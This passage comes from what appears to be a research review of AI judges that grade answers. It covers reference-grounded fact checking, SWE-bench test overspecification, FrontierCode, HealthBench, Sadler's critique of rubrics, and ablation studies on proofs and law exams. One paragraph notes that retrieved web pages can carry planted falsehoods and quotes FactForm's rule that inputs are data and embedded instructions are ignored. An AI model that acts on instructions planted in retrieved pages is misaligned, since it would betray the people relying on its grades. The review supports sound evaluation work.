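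FactForm's lower balanced error is established for only one judge model. Feng and colleagues repeated the grading with another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which declined to score many answers under the simpler prompts. On the 285 labelled answers that it scored under every method, FactForm's balanced error was 0.071, against about 0.05 for the judges given only references. The difference could be due to chance, and these answers were less contested than the rest.

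### Silent, outdated and mistaken sources

For 212 of the 998 questions, the passages did not settle the answer. The judge then had only the references and its own knowledge, and one in ten of the answers that differed from the references and that it did not believe was correct. The passages will settle fewer questions on subjects that Wikipedia covers thinly, including many regions and specialist fields, so the note is less likely to help a correct answer there.

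A note may also give facts from the wrong date. It reflects Wikipedia on the day of the search, so for an undated question from 2020 about the most populous country, it would contradict "China", which was correct in 2020. Storing the date with the question would help, as would telling the model to search for facts as of that date.

Loose wording can lead a judge to accept a wrong answer. One question was which number on the Beaufort scale of wind force equates to a gale. The references give 8, and the answer being graded was 9. According to the note, a gale spans forces 8 and 9, so FactForm scored the answer 0.98, although the annotators considered it incorrect. About one in five answers that the note supported but no reference matched were wrong. Support from a short note is much weaker evidence than a match with a reference.

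A judge given good facts can still read them too literally. Another question asks which team has the nickname "Black Caps". The references name the New Zealand national cricket team, and annotators accepted the answer "New Zealand Cricket". The judge took that name to mean a different body, decided that the note contradicted the answer, and also marked a material error, and the answer scored 0.02.

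Retrieved pages can also contain planted falsehoods. FactForm's prompts tell the model to treat all inputs as data and to ignore any instructions in them, but a false statement on a page can still end up in the note.

### Checking a longer answer point by point

Most professional answers make many claims, and a single note can hardly cover them all. LeMAJ, a judge for answers to legal questions, therefore splits each answer into what its designers call legal data points. According to Nagl, it checks each point against the source material and needs no reference answer.

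LeMAJ's judge takes the points to check from the answer and compares each one with the source material, so an unexpected point can earn credit in the same way as an expected one. This suits cases where someone knows beforehand which documents matter. If the support for an unusual point is in a document outside the source material, the judge can't use it, just as FactForm can't use a page that its search never found.

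The evidence for LeMAJ is mixed. Nagl reports that its correctness scores correlated at 0.70 with those of legal experts on LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks, but at only 0.26 on the designers' own data. A judge that scored correctness without splitting the answer reached 0.02 to 0.08. Splitting may help people too, since agreement among the experts was 0.77 in general and 0.88 when they worked with the data points. The answers came from models and contained errors the researchers had built in. This kind of test shows more about whether a judge catches mistakes than about whether it credits sound points that nobody expected.

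Nagl also points out that splitting an answer into parts organizes the checking but doesn't determine how much each part should count or what grade the answer should get. When two law students argue for opposite conclusions about a contract, the judge can confirm that both describe the statute and the facts accurately, but it can't determine from those checks how good each argument is.

### When software tests reject correct code

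When the answer is a computer program, the judge can run it. A test calls the code with some input and checks what happens, much as a proof checker tests the steps of a formal proof. In principle, this is ideal for unexpected answers, because the result doesn't depend on whether the code resembles anyone's solution. But somebody has to write the tests, and they can be as narrow as an answer key.

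SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, shows how this happens. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a software project and a description of a problem, usually from a user's report. The model writes a change to the code, called a patch. A program then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group failed before the original fix and should now pass. The second checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. Both groups come from the project's history. The developers who fixed the problem wrote the new tests mostly to confirm that their own fix worked.

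*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A form field for dates crashed if someone entered an enormous year, and the person who reported the bug asked only that it stop crashing. The test requires the code to return exactly "0-0-0". A patch that returns what the user entered, as the field already did for other invalid dates, fixes the crash but fails the test. The test works like a reference answer, even though a computer runs it.

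The best-known audit of these tests is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February. The company took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description in 59.4% of these tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of implementation that the description left open. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a working patch that uses another name fails immediately.
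- In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional functions. One original repair had dealt with three separate problems in a mathematics library. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other problems.

The engineers reviewed only hard tasks, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, which means that about 16% of the 500 are flawed even if every other task is sound. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, cites its earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

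Narrow tests also favor models that have already seen the original repair. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled the name from the project's release notes while working on the task. A model that solved the problem without knowing the name would probably have failed. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's public tasks are broken. Overly strict tests were again among the main causes.

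Reviews by engineers are expensive, so Aggarwal and Hu had two AI judges examine the tests. Each judge read the task description and the tests, but not the original repair or any model's patch, and decided whether every reasonable, correct patch would pass. Aggarwal and Hu counted a task as overspecified when both judges thought some would fail. On tasks with known labels, the pair of judges found 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

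The 30 best systems on SWE-bench Verified solved on average 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. To check whether the flagged tasks were simply harder, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the test requirements that the description did not support, then ran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behavior. With the looser tests, 61% of them passed.

Not all of these patches were correct, because looser tests also let through some wrong ones. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of those tasks the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these rejections that were wrongful. If all the patches that passed were correct, each of the 30 systems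 would gain 33 to 60 tasks, and 28 systems would change rank.

Making tests stricter can cause them to reject valid patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) generated additional tests to catch wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted. A manual check found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests demanded behavior specific to the original repair, and the researchers had to correct them. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, points out that this figure counts tasks with faulty tests, which is different from the share of valid patches those tests would reject.

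Tests written from the start to check behavior may avoid much of this conflict. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE, a benchmark by the company Datacurve, uses hand-written tests that check what a program visibly does, however it is implemented. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve compared 30 tasks from DeepSWE with 30 from SWE-Bench Pro. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, while DeepSWE's tests rejected 1.1% and accepted 0.3%. However, Datacurve was assessing its own benchmark, and an AI judge decided which solutions were correct.

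### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

Maintainers, the people who look after a software project, may reject a patch that passes every test. FrontierCode, a benchmark by the coding company Cognition, grades patches on whether a maintainer would merge them. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of well-known projects write the tasks and the criteria. Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. The rest cover quality, such as readable code, and add weighted points.

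The designers planned for unexpected solutions. An AI tool adapts the tests to the names and error messages in the submitted code, so that a patch doesn't fail just because it uses a different function name. Each task's author also writes a second valid solution that differs from the main one. If that second solution fails, the criteria are too rigid. One extra solution per task is a good way to find a common alternative, but it will miss most of the rare ones. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but they apply that figure to wrongful acceptances in one place and to both wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections in another.

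A stricter standard also creates new grounds for rejection. One task asks the model to write a function for warnings and use it throughout the project. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text as with the approved solution, but the patch fails a blocker. Lu and colleagues defend this by arguing that a later change to the function could send the lines to different places. Their demand is reasonable for a benchmark of what maintainers would merge, though the rejection would be wrong if the benchmark were meant to measure only whether code works.

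Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) takes this further. Its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria and put more emphasis on requirements that the instructions do not state. For example, a model that fixes a bug in one part of the code should also fix the same bug in a related part. OpenAI's auditors had counted unstated requirements as flaws in SWE-bench Verified. The two positions are compatible only if a competent developer could infer the requirement from the project, which is much more plausible for a second copy of a bug than for the name `edit_only`.

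The new version's developers did not treat the projects' own repairs as the standard either. In 80% of the tasks, their reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because their reviews often found subtle faults in those changes. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. A single failed blocker reduces a task's score to zero, so an otherwise good patch can get no credit because one criterion is stricter than the maintainers' real standard.

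## Grading against criteria alone

A judge can also work from criteria alone, without a reference answer or outside evidence. The argument for this is that criteria can describe what makes an answer good without naming the answer. The criterion "each step follows from the earlier ones, and together they establish the result" fits both the proof by induction that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² and the proof that uses a growing square of dots. Two law students can both satisfy "states the legal requirement, applies it to the facts and answers the strongest objection" while reaching opposite conclusions. Criteria like these rarely go out of date, and no one-sided search can bias the judge against an unusual answer. In principle, any route to a good answer can satisfy them, including one that nobody has thought of.

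Grading against criteria alone works only if the judge recognizes when an answer meets a criterion and the criteria cover everything that makes an answer good.

### General and task-specific criteria

The criteria above are general. A task-specific one might be "notes that the buyer was 17 and needed a parent's consent". General criteria allow for more kinds of answer, but the judge needs to know more to apply them. To decide whether an answer "states the legal requirement", the judge has to know which requirement applies. A task-specific criterion includes that information, but whoever wrote it has already decided which points matter.

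An early German study shows how badly an AI judge can do without a rubric or sample solution. In *On the Suitability of pre-trained foundational LLMs for Analysis*, Wendlinger, Braun and colleagues (2024) had open models such as Llama 3 grade take-home solutions to one criminal-law case on the German scale from 0 to 18. The models saw some graded examples but otherwise had to rely on a general idea of good legal work. Their grades' correlations with the human grades were near zero, and some were negative. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best was about 0.058.

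Part of the problem was the age of the models. Al Zubaer and colleagues had newer ones grade 71 of these solutions and 16 public-law exams. With a rubric and a sample solution, GPT-5 reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.60 in criminal law and 0.91 in public law. Nagl reports that with neither aid the figures were 0.31 and 0.58, low but well above zero. He adds that the rubric helped GPT-5 more than the sample solution did, but that the same aids lowered GPT-5.1's agreement. In another study he cites, GPT-5 graded 205 scripts from four American law exams. Its correlation with the professors' grades was 0.66 to 0.80 with a bare prompt and 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric.

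These gains don't show that task-specific criteria help with unexpected answers. In the German data, the human graders had worked from the same sample solutions that the judge later received. If they marked down a sound but unusual solution, a judge that made the same mistake would agree with them more closely.

Task-specific rubrics also take a lot of expert time. *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of legal practice, scores case analyses on their conclusion, facts, reasoning and use of statutes. According to Nagl, experts took about three hours to build each item, including its rubric.

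### HealthBench

The largest test of whether judges can apply expert criteria comes from HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025 that grades answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. To check the judge, GPT-4.1, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on whether a response met a criterion. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

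*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for the judge. The F1 for a verdict such as "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that were right with the share of the criteria really met that it marked "met". Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". It is useful here because a judge that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of the physicians' verdicts but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

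The physicians disagreed with one another in 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that they agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses and differed on borderline ones. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but were no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Giving more context in the questions might therefore remove some of the disagreement. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a later Chinese benchmark, uses the same measure to compare two groups of physicians and also found substantial but uneven agreement.

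HealthBench is weaker evidence for task-specific criteria than it appears. Most of its criteria apply to only one conversation each, but the comparison with physicians used only 34 criteria that each apply to many conversations. The physicians also judged only whether a response met a listed criterion, so their verdicts can't show whether it had some merit that the list left out.

### Criteria as a sample

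In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009), the Australian education researcher Sadler makes the classic argument that lists of criteria leave things out. He was writing about university work with no single best answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations. Many universities wanted teachers to announce fixed criteria, judge the work on each one separately and combine the results by a formula, which he calls analytic grading. In holistic grading, the teacher judges the work as a whole first and gives reasons afterwards.

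Sadler first argues that any list of criteria is a sample from a larger pool. Published lists for essays usually have 6 to 12 criteria. He once collected more than 50 from such lists, and even that collection was incomplete. Even when teachers choose criteria carefully, some works will have important features that none of the chosen criteria cover. He thinks a longer list doesn't solve the problem, because the more pieces a judgment is broken into, the harder it is to put them back together.

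Sometimes a teacher can name the quality that makes a piece of work outstanding, but it isn't on the list of grading criteria. Sadler calls this an "emergent" criterion. The teacher must ignore it under the rules, because announcing a fixed list amounts to promising to grade by nothing else. Some qualities are even harder to include because nobody can put them into words.

Sadler also describes a gap between overall and itemized judgments. A teacher may consider a work brilliant although it is not outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre although it does well on all of them. He attributes this partly to adding up points, which lets any strength make up for any weakness. A teacher may feel instead that one exceptional quality outweighs several faults, or that good presentation can't make up for writing on the wrong topic. Adding points also leaves out how qualities interact, and even six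 criteria form 15 pairs.

Teachers who notice the gap often change the scores on individual criteria until the total matches the grade they think the work deserves. Sadler learned this from conversations with academics, which is fairly weak evidence, but a small study supports him. In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked 12 lecturers at two English universities to think aloud while each graded two assignments. The lecturers judged the work as a whole. Many did not use the written criteria, and those who did mostly used them afterwards to check, refine or justify a grade.

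A human grader can credit good work that the list doesn't fit by changing the scores to fit the grade, though this looks like cheating. An AI judge that sees one criterion at a time, while a program adds up the points, can't do this. It may therefore reject more valid unexpected answers than human graders with the same rubric, because it follows the rubric more faithfully.

Sadler's argument excludes tasks where the criteria fully define quality, such as a technical solution that only has to work, run efficiently and handle difficult inputs. Code written to meet a complete specification comes close to this.

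### Testing whether criteria are sufficient

Sadler proposes a strict test for a set of criteria. People first try to find, create or adapt a work that is undoubtedly outstanding but does not excel on all the criteria. They then try to find, create or adapt one that is strong on all the criteria but not actually good. The criteria are sufficient only to the extent that both searches fail. If the criteria are meant for an AI judge, a work found in the first search is one the judge could wrongly reject, and a work found in the second is one it could wrongly accept.

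Suppose a town asks how to end the traffic jams on its only bridge, and supplies hourly traffic counts and a road map. The judge has four yes-or-no criteria worth 10 points in total, and an answer needs 6 points to pass.

The first answer points out that the jams occur only at 8 o'clock, when the factory shift and the school day both begin. It proposes starting the shift half an hour later from next Monday. The second answer quotes the same counts and proposes a second lane on the bridge and new traffic lights, with costs and a timetable. But the map shows that the road beyond the bridge has only one lane, so the jam would move a few meters.

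| Criterion | Points | Later shift | Second lane and lights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uses the counts to show when the jams occur | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Proposes at least two measures | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Estimates the cost of each measure | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gives a timetable | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 10 |

Both searches succeed. The best answer fails and a useless one gets full marks, so the criteria are insufficient. The person who wrote the rubric probably expected a list of building projects, for which it is reasonable to require two measures and a cost estimate.

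Replacing the second criterion with "proposes something that would end the jams" would let the later shift pass with 7 points. The second lane would score 7 or less, depending on the lights, and would still pass if it kept all 7 of its other points. It would be sure to fail only if the new criterion were a condition for passing. The judge would also have to work out what would end the jams. More general criteria usually leave such work to the judge, and *No Free Labels* found that judges without a reference do poorly on questions they can't answer themselves.

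The test can show that criteria are insufficient but can't prove that they are sufficient, because an answer nobody tried may still show that they fall short. It also depends on people who can recognize outstanding work without using the criteria. Language models can help by writing many varied answers for those people to judge.

Nagl describes a real case that resembles the second search, a Polish study of the exam for the country's public-procurement appeals board. The AI judge had the examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave three model-written rulings between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points.

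### Why a stated standard still has advantages

The main reply to Sadler is that people can check and contest a stated standard. Nagl calls grading auditable when someone can check the standard, its application to each script and the final decision. German examiners must apply their standards for a task to every script alike and give each candidate the essential reasons for the grade. If a grader offers only an overall impression, a candidate has little to argue against. In the bridge example, anyone who reads the score sheet can see that the later shift lost three points for being a single measure, and can object that one good measure is enough.

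Stated criteria also help graders agree. In a German mock exam that Nagl cites, the spread between human graders was 5.25 points on the 18-point scale without a point scheme and 2.94 with one. Sadler himself lists weaknesses of holistic grading, such as the influence of the previously graded script, bias about the student, and a slow drift towards leniency or severity. He concludes only that holistic grading deserves more research.

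But he also warns that careful scoring creates a "veil of rigour" that makes the result harder to question. He is right about missing criteria, because a candidate can easily attack a bad criterion on the score sheet but has to argue from scratch for one that isn't there. German law leaves some room for missing criteria, since a point scheme is only an aid and the examiner may depart from it. An AI judge can't do so unless its designers allow it.

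### The hidden reference

A rubric can encode one particular solution even when the judge never sees a reference answer. Suppose someone bases a rubric for the sum of odd numbers on the proof by induction. The criteria might be "checks the case *n* = 1", "assumes the result for *n*" and "adds the next odd number, 2*n* + 1". The proof with dots would meet at most the first, so a judge using this rubric will reject it, along with other valid proofs that don't use induction.

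This can be worse than showing the judge a model solution, because a judge that sees the solution can at least be told to credit other sound approaches, as in BenGER. If it sees only the three criteria, it has no indication that they came from a single proof.

The problem matters for training, where developers often generate rubrics from reference answers because experts are expensive. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that much of this work assumes such rubrics are about as informative as expert-written ones. The evidence for that assumption comes from fields with unusually clear reference answers. They consider it an open question whether it holds in fields such as law, where experts dispute the references themselves. Having an expert write the rubric doesn't guarantee that it will credit other valid answers, since the expert may also have one solution in mind.

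An easy way to check a rubric is to give it to someone who knows the subject but hasn't seen the model solution, and ask them to write the answer it seems to describe. If they reproduce the solution step by step, a judge using the rubric is in effect grading against a reference.

### Comparing answers in pairs

If good lawyers recognize qualities they can't list, they might judge better by choosing between two answers. Yang and colleagues tested this with 51 practicing lawyers and 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and judgment. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with Harvey's expert-written rubric or compared answers of the same kind in pairs.

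| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual comparisons that favored the intended better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The first row makes the difference look larger than it is for a single lawyer. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each comparison is right two times in three and the errors are independent, the majority will be right more than nine times in ten. Pooling rubric scores doesn't help in the same way, because the average still reflects what the rubric rewards. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so most criteria did little to separate the levels. All eight AI judges also did better comparing pairs than using the rubric.

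The most serious objection concerns length. The answer intended to be better was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so always choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did overall. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the weaker answer in 300 comparisons with a new version longer than the excellent one, and had 12 of the lawyers repeat those comparisons. The lawyers chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

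To estimate how much length mattered, they assumed that it had helped the excellent answer before the change exactly as much as it hurt it afterwards. If *L* is the effect of length and *Q* the effect of everything else, then

0.703 = 0.5 + *Q* + *L* and 0.437 = 0.5 + *Q* − *L*.

This gives *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. That isn't necessarily bias, because longer legal answers may contain more useful analysis, and the new versions may have improved in other ways. But it leaves much less evidence that the lawyers recognized qualities the rubrics had missed.

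The intended order of the answers is also uncertain. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in only 69 of 100 pairs. Because the instructions raised or lowered all six dimensions together, the answers lacked the mixed strengths and weaknesses of real legal work. Nagl adds that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers, so better rubrics might have improved the results. In the study of American law exams, using the professor's rubric to compare scripts in pairs was no more accurate than using it to score them.

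Even if the result holds, it provides little evidence about valid unexpected answers, because Yang and colleagues did not deliberately include any. A grader who compares an unfamiliar argument with a conventional one may well choose the conventional one. Comparison also only ranks the answers, so the grader still picks one over the other when both are right or both are wrong.

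## What happens when each kind of grounding is removed

Researchers use ablations, which grade the same answers with and without a grounding, to see what that grounding contributes. Several groups have run ablations that gave the judge a reference answer, a rubric, both or neither, and their results differ on which matters more. Most of them measure how closely the judge's scores match other scores, which can improve even while the judge rejects more of the good answers that nobody expected.

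### Competition proofs

Proofs are a useful test because many problems have several valid ones. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) introduced ProofBench in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. It contains 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the reference solutions into a 7-point marking scheme. Five people with experience of high-level competitions then graded the proofs. They had the marking schemes but were told to treat them as descriptions of the expected route and to credit other valid methods.

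Six models then graded the same proofs under four conditions. The table shows how far their scores were from the experts' on average, in points out of 7.

| Judge | Scheme and reference | Scheme only | Reference only | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3 | 0.964 | 1.069 | 1.330 | 1.680 |
| GPT-5 | 1.055 | 1.018 | 1.400 | 1.708 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.342 | 1.142 | 1.910 | 2.107 |
| o4-mini | 1.367 | 1.234 | 1.504 | 1.914 |
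| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.357 | 1.298 | 2.736 | 2.842 |
| GPT-4o | 2.197 | 1.827 | 2.371 | 3.001 |

Every judge did worst when given neither the marking scheme nor the reference solution, and the scheme helped much more than the solution. Only o3 did better with both than with the scheme alone, and the difference was within the margin of error.

But a judge with "scheme only" still had much of the reference, because a model had written the scheme from it. One problem is to prove that a certain polynomial has a root that is not real. The scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials lack a term of the same degree, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial lacks two neighboring terms, and 2 for proving that such a polynomial cannot have only distinct real roots. Either of two standard proofs earns the points for the last step, but all four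 steps belong to a single route.

Without grounding, o3 scored weak proofs, which the experts had given 0 to 2 points, 1.7 points too high on average. It scored strong proofs, worth 5 to 7 points, 0.8 points lower than it did with both documents, so grounding helped it credit good proofs as well as catch bad ones.

This doesn't show that good proofs by unusual routes benefited. Ma and colleagues do not say how many of the 435 proofs took such a route. If grounding raised the scores of nine out of ten strong proofs by 1.2 points each and lowered the score of the tenth, an unusual one, by 2.8, the average would still rise by 0.8. Strong proofs were also scarce. Even the best of the three models earned 6 or 7 points on fewer than 30% of the problems, so the errors in the table mostly reflect how the judges scored flawed proofs.

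Part of the benefit probably came from giving the judge the same scheme as the human graders. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a new scheme, written by the same model from the same instructions, its scores moved further from the experts'. A developer with no human graders to match can expect a smaller gain from a generated scheme.

Their final judge, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 runs with both documents, which reduces the error to 0.926. They had it pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 further problems. The experts gave its picks 4.14 points on average, compared with 4.62 for the best possible picks and 2.48 for those of a judge that only marked proofs correct or incorrect. This is an impressive result, but wrongful rejection does little harm in this use, because a judge that marks down an unusual proof can still pick a good conventional one.

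### Flexible and strict instructions

A judge with both documents still needs instructions on how literally to apply them. Ma and colleagues compared a flexible instruction, which let the judge match a valid alternative to equivalent points in the scheme, with a strict one, which required it to penalize any deviation. In the table, ranking is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the judge puts the proofs of a problem in the same order as the experts and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

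| Judge | Error, flexible | Error, strict | Ranking, flexible | Ranking, strict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3 | 0.964 | 1.095 | 0.502 | 0.457 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.342 | 1.231 | 0.529 | 0.475 |
| o4-mini | 1.367 | 1.266 | 0.476 | 0.443 |

The strongest judge, o3, had a lower error with the flexible instruction, while the two weaker judges did better with the strict one. Ma and colleagues conclude that stronger models can apply a scheme flexibly and that weaker ones need firmer guidance.

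The rankings suggest another explanation. The strict instruction made all three judges slightly worse at ordering proofs and lowered their average scores by 0.30 to 0.37 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had been too generous, so lower scores brought them closer to the experts, but o3's average score had already been almost exactly right.

Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, found a similar effect in two university programming exams. They told judges to award the minimum defensible score and never to give partial credit for code that did not run correctly. All 17 open-weight models became less accurate on the first exam, but seven improved on the second because the harsh instruction offset the judges' tendency to mark that exam too generously.

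Telling a generous judge to be stricter is therefore a poor way to correct its scores when unusual answers matter. Subtracting the average excess from every score would correct the mean equally well, without telling the judge to penalize answers that take a different route.

### Exams where the official answer mattered most

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, got nearly the opposite result with questions from Taiwanese national exams. In that paper, "rubric" means the official answer plus any criteria. Six judges (two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort) graded model-written answers to 12 questions. Lin then removed the criteria, and then the official answer too.

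The intraclass correlation was 0.880 when the judges had both the official answer and the criteria, 0.888 when they had only the official answer, and 0.628 when they had neither. Adding the criteria to the official answer brought no improvement that Lin could measure. Scores also rose by 7.4% of full marks when the judges had neither the answer nor the criteria.

The loss was concentrated in questions that judges could check only against the key. Lin measured how far apart the judges placed different answers to the same question. This spread shrank to about a third on the questions that needed the key, but stayed the same on a mathematics question and a civics question that the judges could work out for themselves. This fits the finding of Krumdick and colleagues that judges most need a reference for questions they can't answer themselves.

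However, no human graded these answers, so Lin's figures show only how well the judges agreed with one another. No one labelled the valid unexpected answers either, so removing the key might have led judges to credit more of them without affecting the reported figures. The sample was also small. Only five of the 12 questions separated the answers well, and three of the 12 were essays for which the exam board had published no official answer.

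Habibullah and colleagues provide some support from real student work. In their first exam, 570 students wrote code for computer vision tasks, and two people graded each submission. Gemini Flash-Lite, an inexpensive judge, gave on average 1.78 points too few out of 35 when it had the reference solution and 3.30 points too many when it didn't. Removing the grading guidelines or the breakdown of points changed its average error by at most 0.12 points. But the judge still had criteria in these tests, because the prompt included the question's rubric.

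One of their judges, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, marked the first exam far too harshly when it had the reference solution. Removing the reference cut its average error from 7.49 points to 4.37. Habibullah and colleagues suspect that it had relied too heavily on the reference. If so, it may have been withholding points from code that worked but looked different from the reference. The comparison uses total marks, though, so it doesn't show how many such scripts there were. On the second exam, removing the reference made almost no difference to this judge.

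### Law exams and the value of a point scheme

Al Zubaer and colleagues found a result closer to ProofBench's on German law exams. The next table adds the conditions in which the judge had only one of the two aids. Each cell gives the quadratic weighted kappa between the judge's grades and the human grades, first for criminal law and then for public law.

| Judge | Neither | Rubric only | Sample solution only | Both |
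|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 0.31 / 0.58 | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.39 / 0.79 | 0.60 / 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.16 / 0.57 | 0.48 / 0.86 | 0.43 / 0.68 | 0.57 / 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.31 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.69 | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.18 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.40 | 0.15 / 0.47 | 0.09 / 0.36 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, like GPT-5, gained more from the rubric than from the sample solution. The criminal-law solution was more detailed than the rubric and included notes on how to treat mistakes. Al Zubaer and colleagues therefore think the rubric helped because its structure showed the judge how many points each part was worth.

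In criminal law, GPT-5's grades were closer to the human graders' when it was given a rubric than when it was given the sample solution the graders had worked from. A legal expert wrote the rubric after the graders had finished, so it could not have influenced their grades. This makes the result more convincing than the one in public law, where the judge received the instructor's own scheme.

The pattern does not hold for every model. GPT-5.2 gained more from the sample solution in criminal law, and GPT-5.1 got worse with every addition in both subjects. It is unclear why, but developers should test a grounding on the exact model that will use it. The condition with neither aid also lacked the task-specific instructions, so the missing documents may account for only part of its low scores.

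The criminal-law scripts all answer one case, and the public-law scripts all answer another. The criminal-law students had months to write and could use any source, so they may well have taken several defensible routes, though nobody counted how many.

A Thai bar-exam study that Nagl cites suggests that AI judges may favor the more common view. Human examiners scored the same answers differently on points the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible.

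### Proofs that all follow the reference

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, built Trojan-Bench from the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They took the reference solutions and inserted errors that should lower the score by a chosen number of points. Two people graded the 48 resulting solutions.

The judges graded each solution with both the reference and the marking scheme, or with neither. Grounding raised their quadratic weighted kappa by 0.06 on average. The best judge without grounding reached 0.53. With grounding, the judges stayed below 0.70 in this test, while the two human graders reached 0.76 with each other. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without grounding. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often could not follow the reference solution and made up parts of their response.

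Every solution in Trojan-Bench starts from the reference, so the benchmark contains no valid unexpected answers and can't show whether grounding leads judges to penalize them. It also gives the reference an unusual advantage, since a judge can find many of the errors by looking for differences between the solution and the reference. The average gain of 0.06 is modest given that advantage. Comparing texts this way would also lead a judge to reject a sound proof that takes a different route from the reference.

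Judges can be given several references to allow for other routes. *RefGrader* (2025) sorts known solutions into groups and gives the judge the group most similar to the proof it is grading. A similar reference improved most measures even without a rubric, and adding a rubric improved them further. But the method still matches a proof unlike any known solution to the nearest group, and the judge may mistake the differences for errors.

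### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from overlap between the documents. ProofBench's marking schemes restate the reference solution and add point values, so a judge with the scheme loses little when the reference is removed. The official answer to a short exam question probably covers most of what the criteria would list, so a judge with that answer can do without the criteria. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) describes a scoring system for short school answers that had both a rubric and a model-written sample solution. Removing the solution changed the system's F1 score by only 0.1 points on average.

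These results do not show that either document is useless, because in each case the judge kept another document that told it what to expect. When researchers removed both, most judges did worse.

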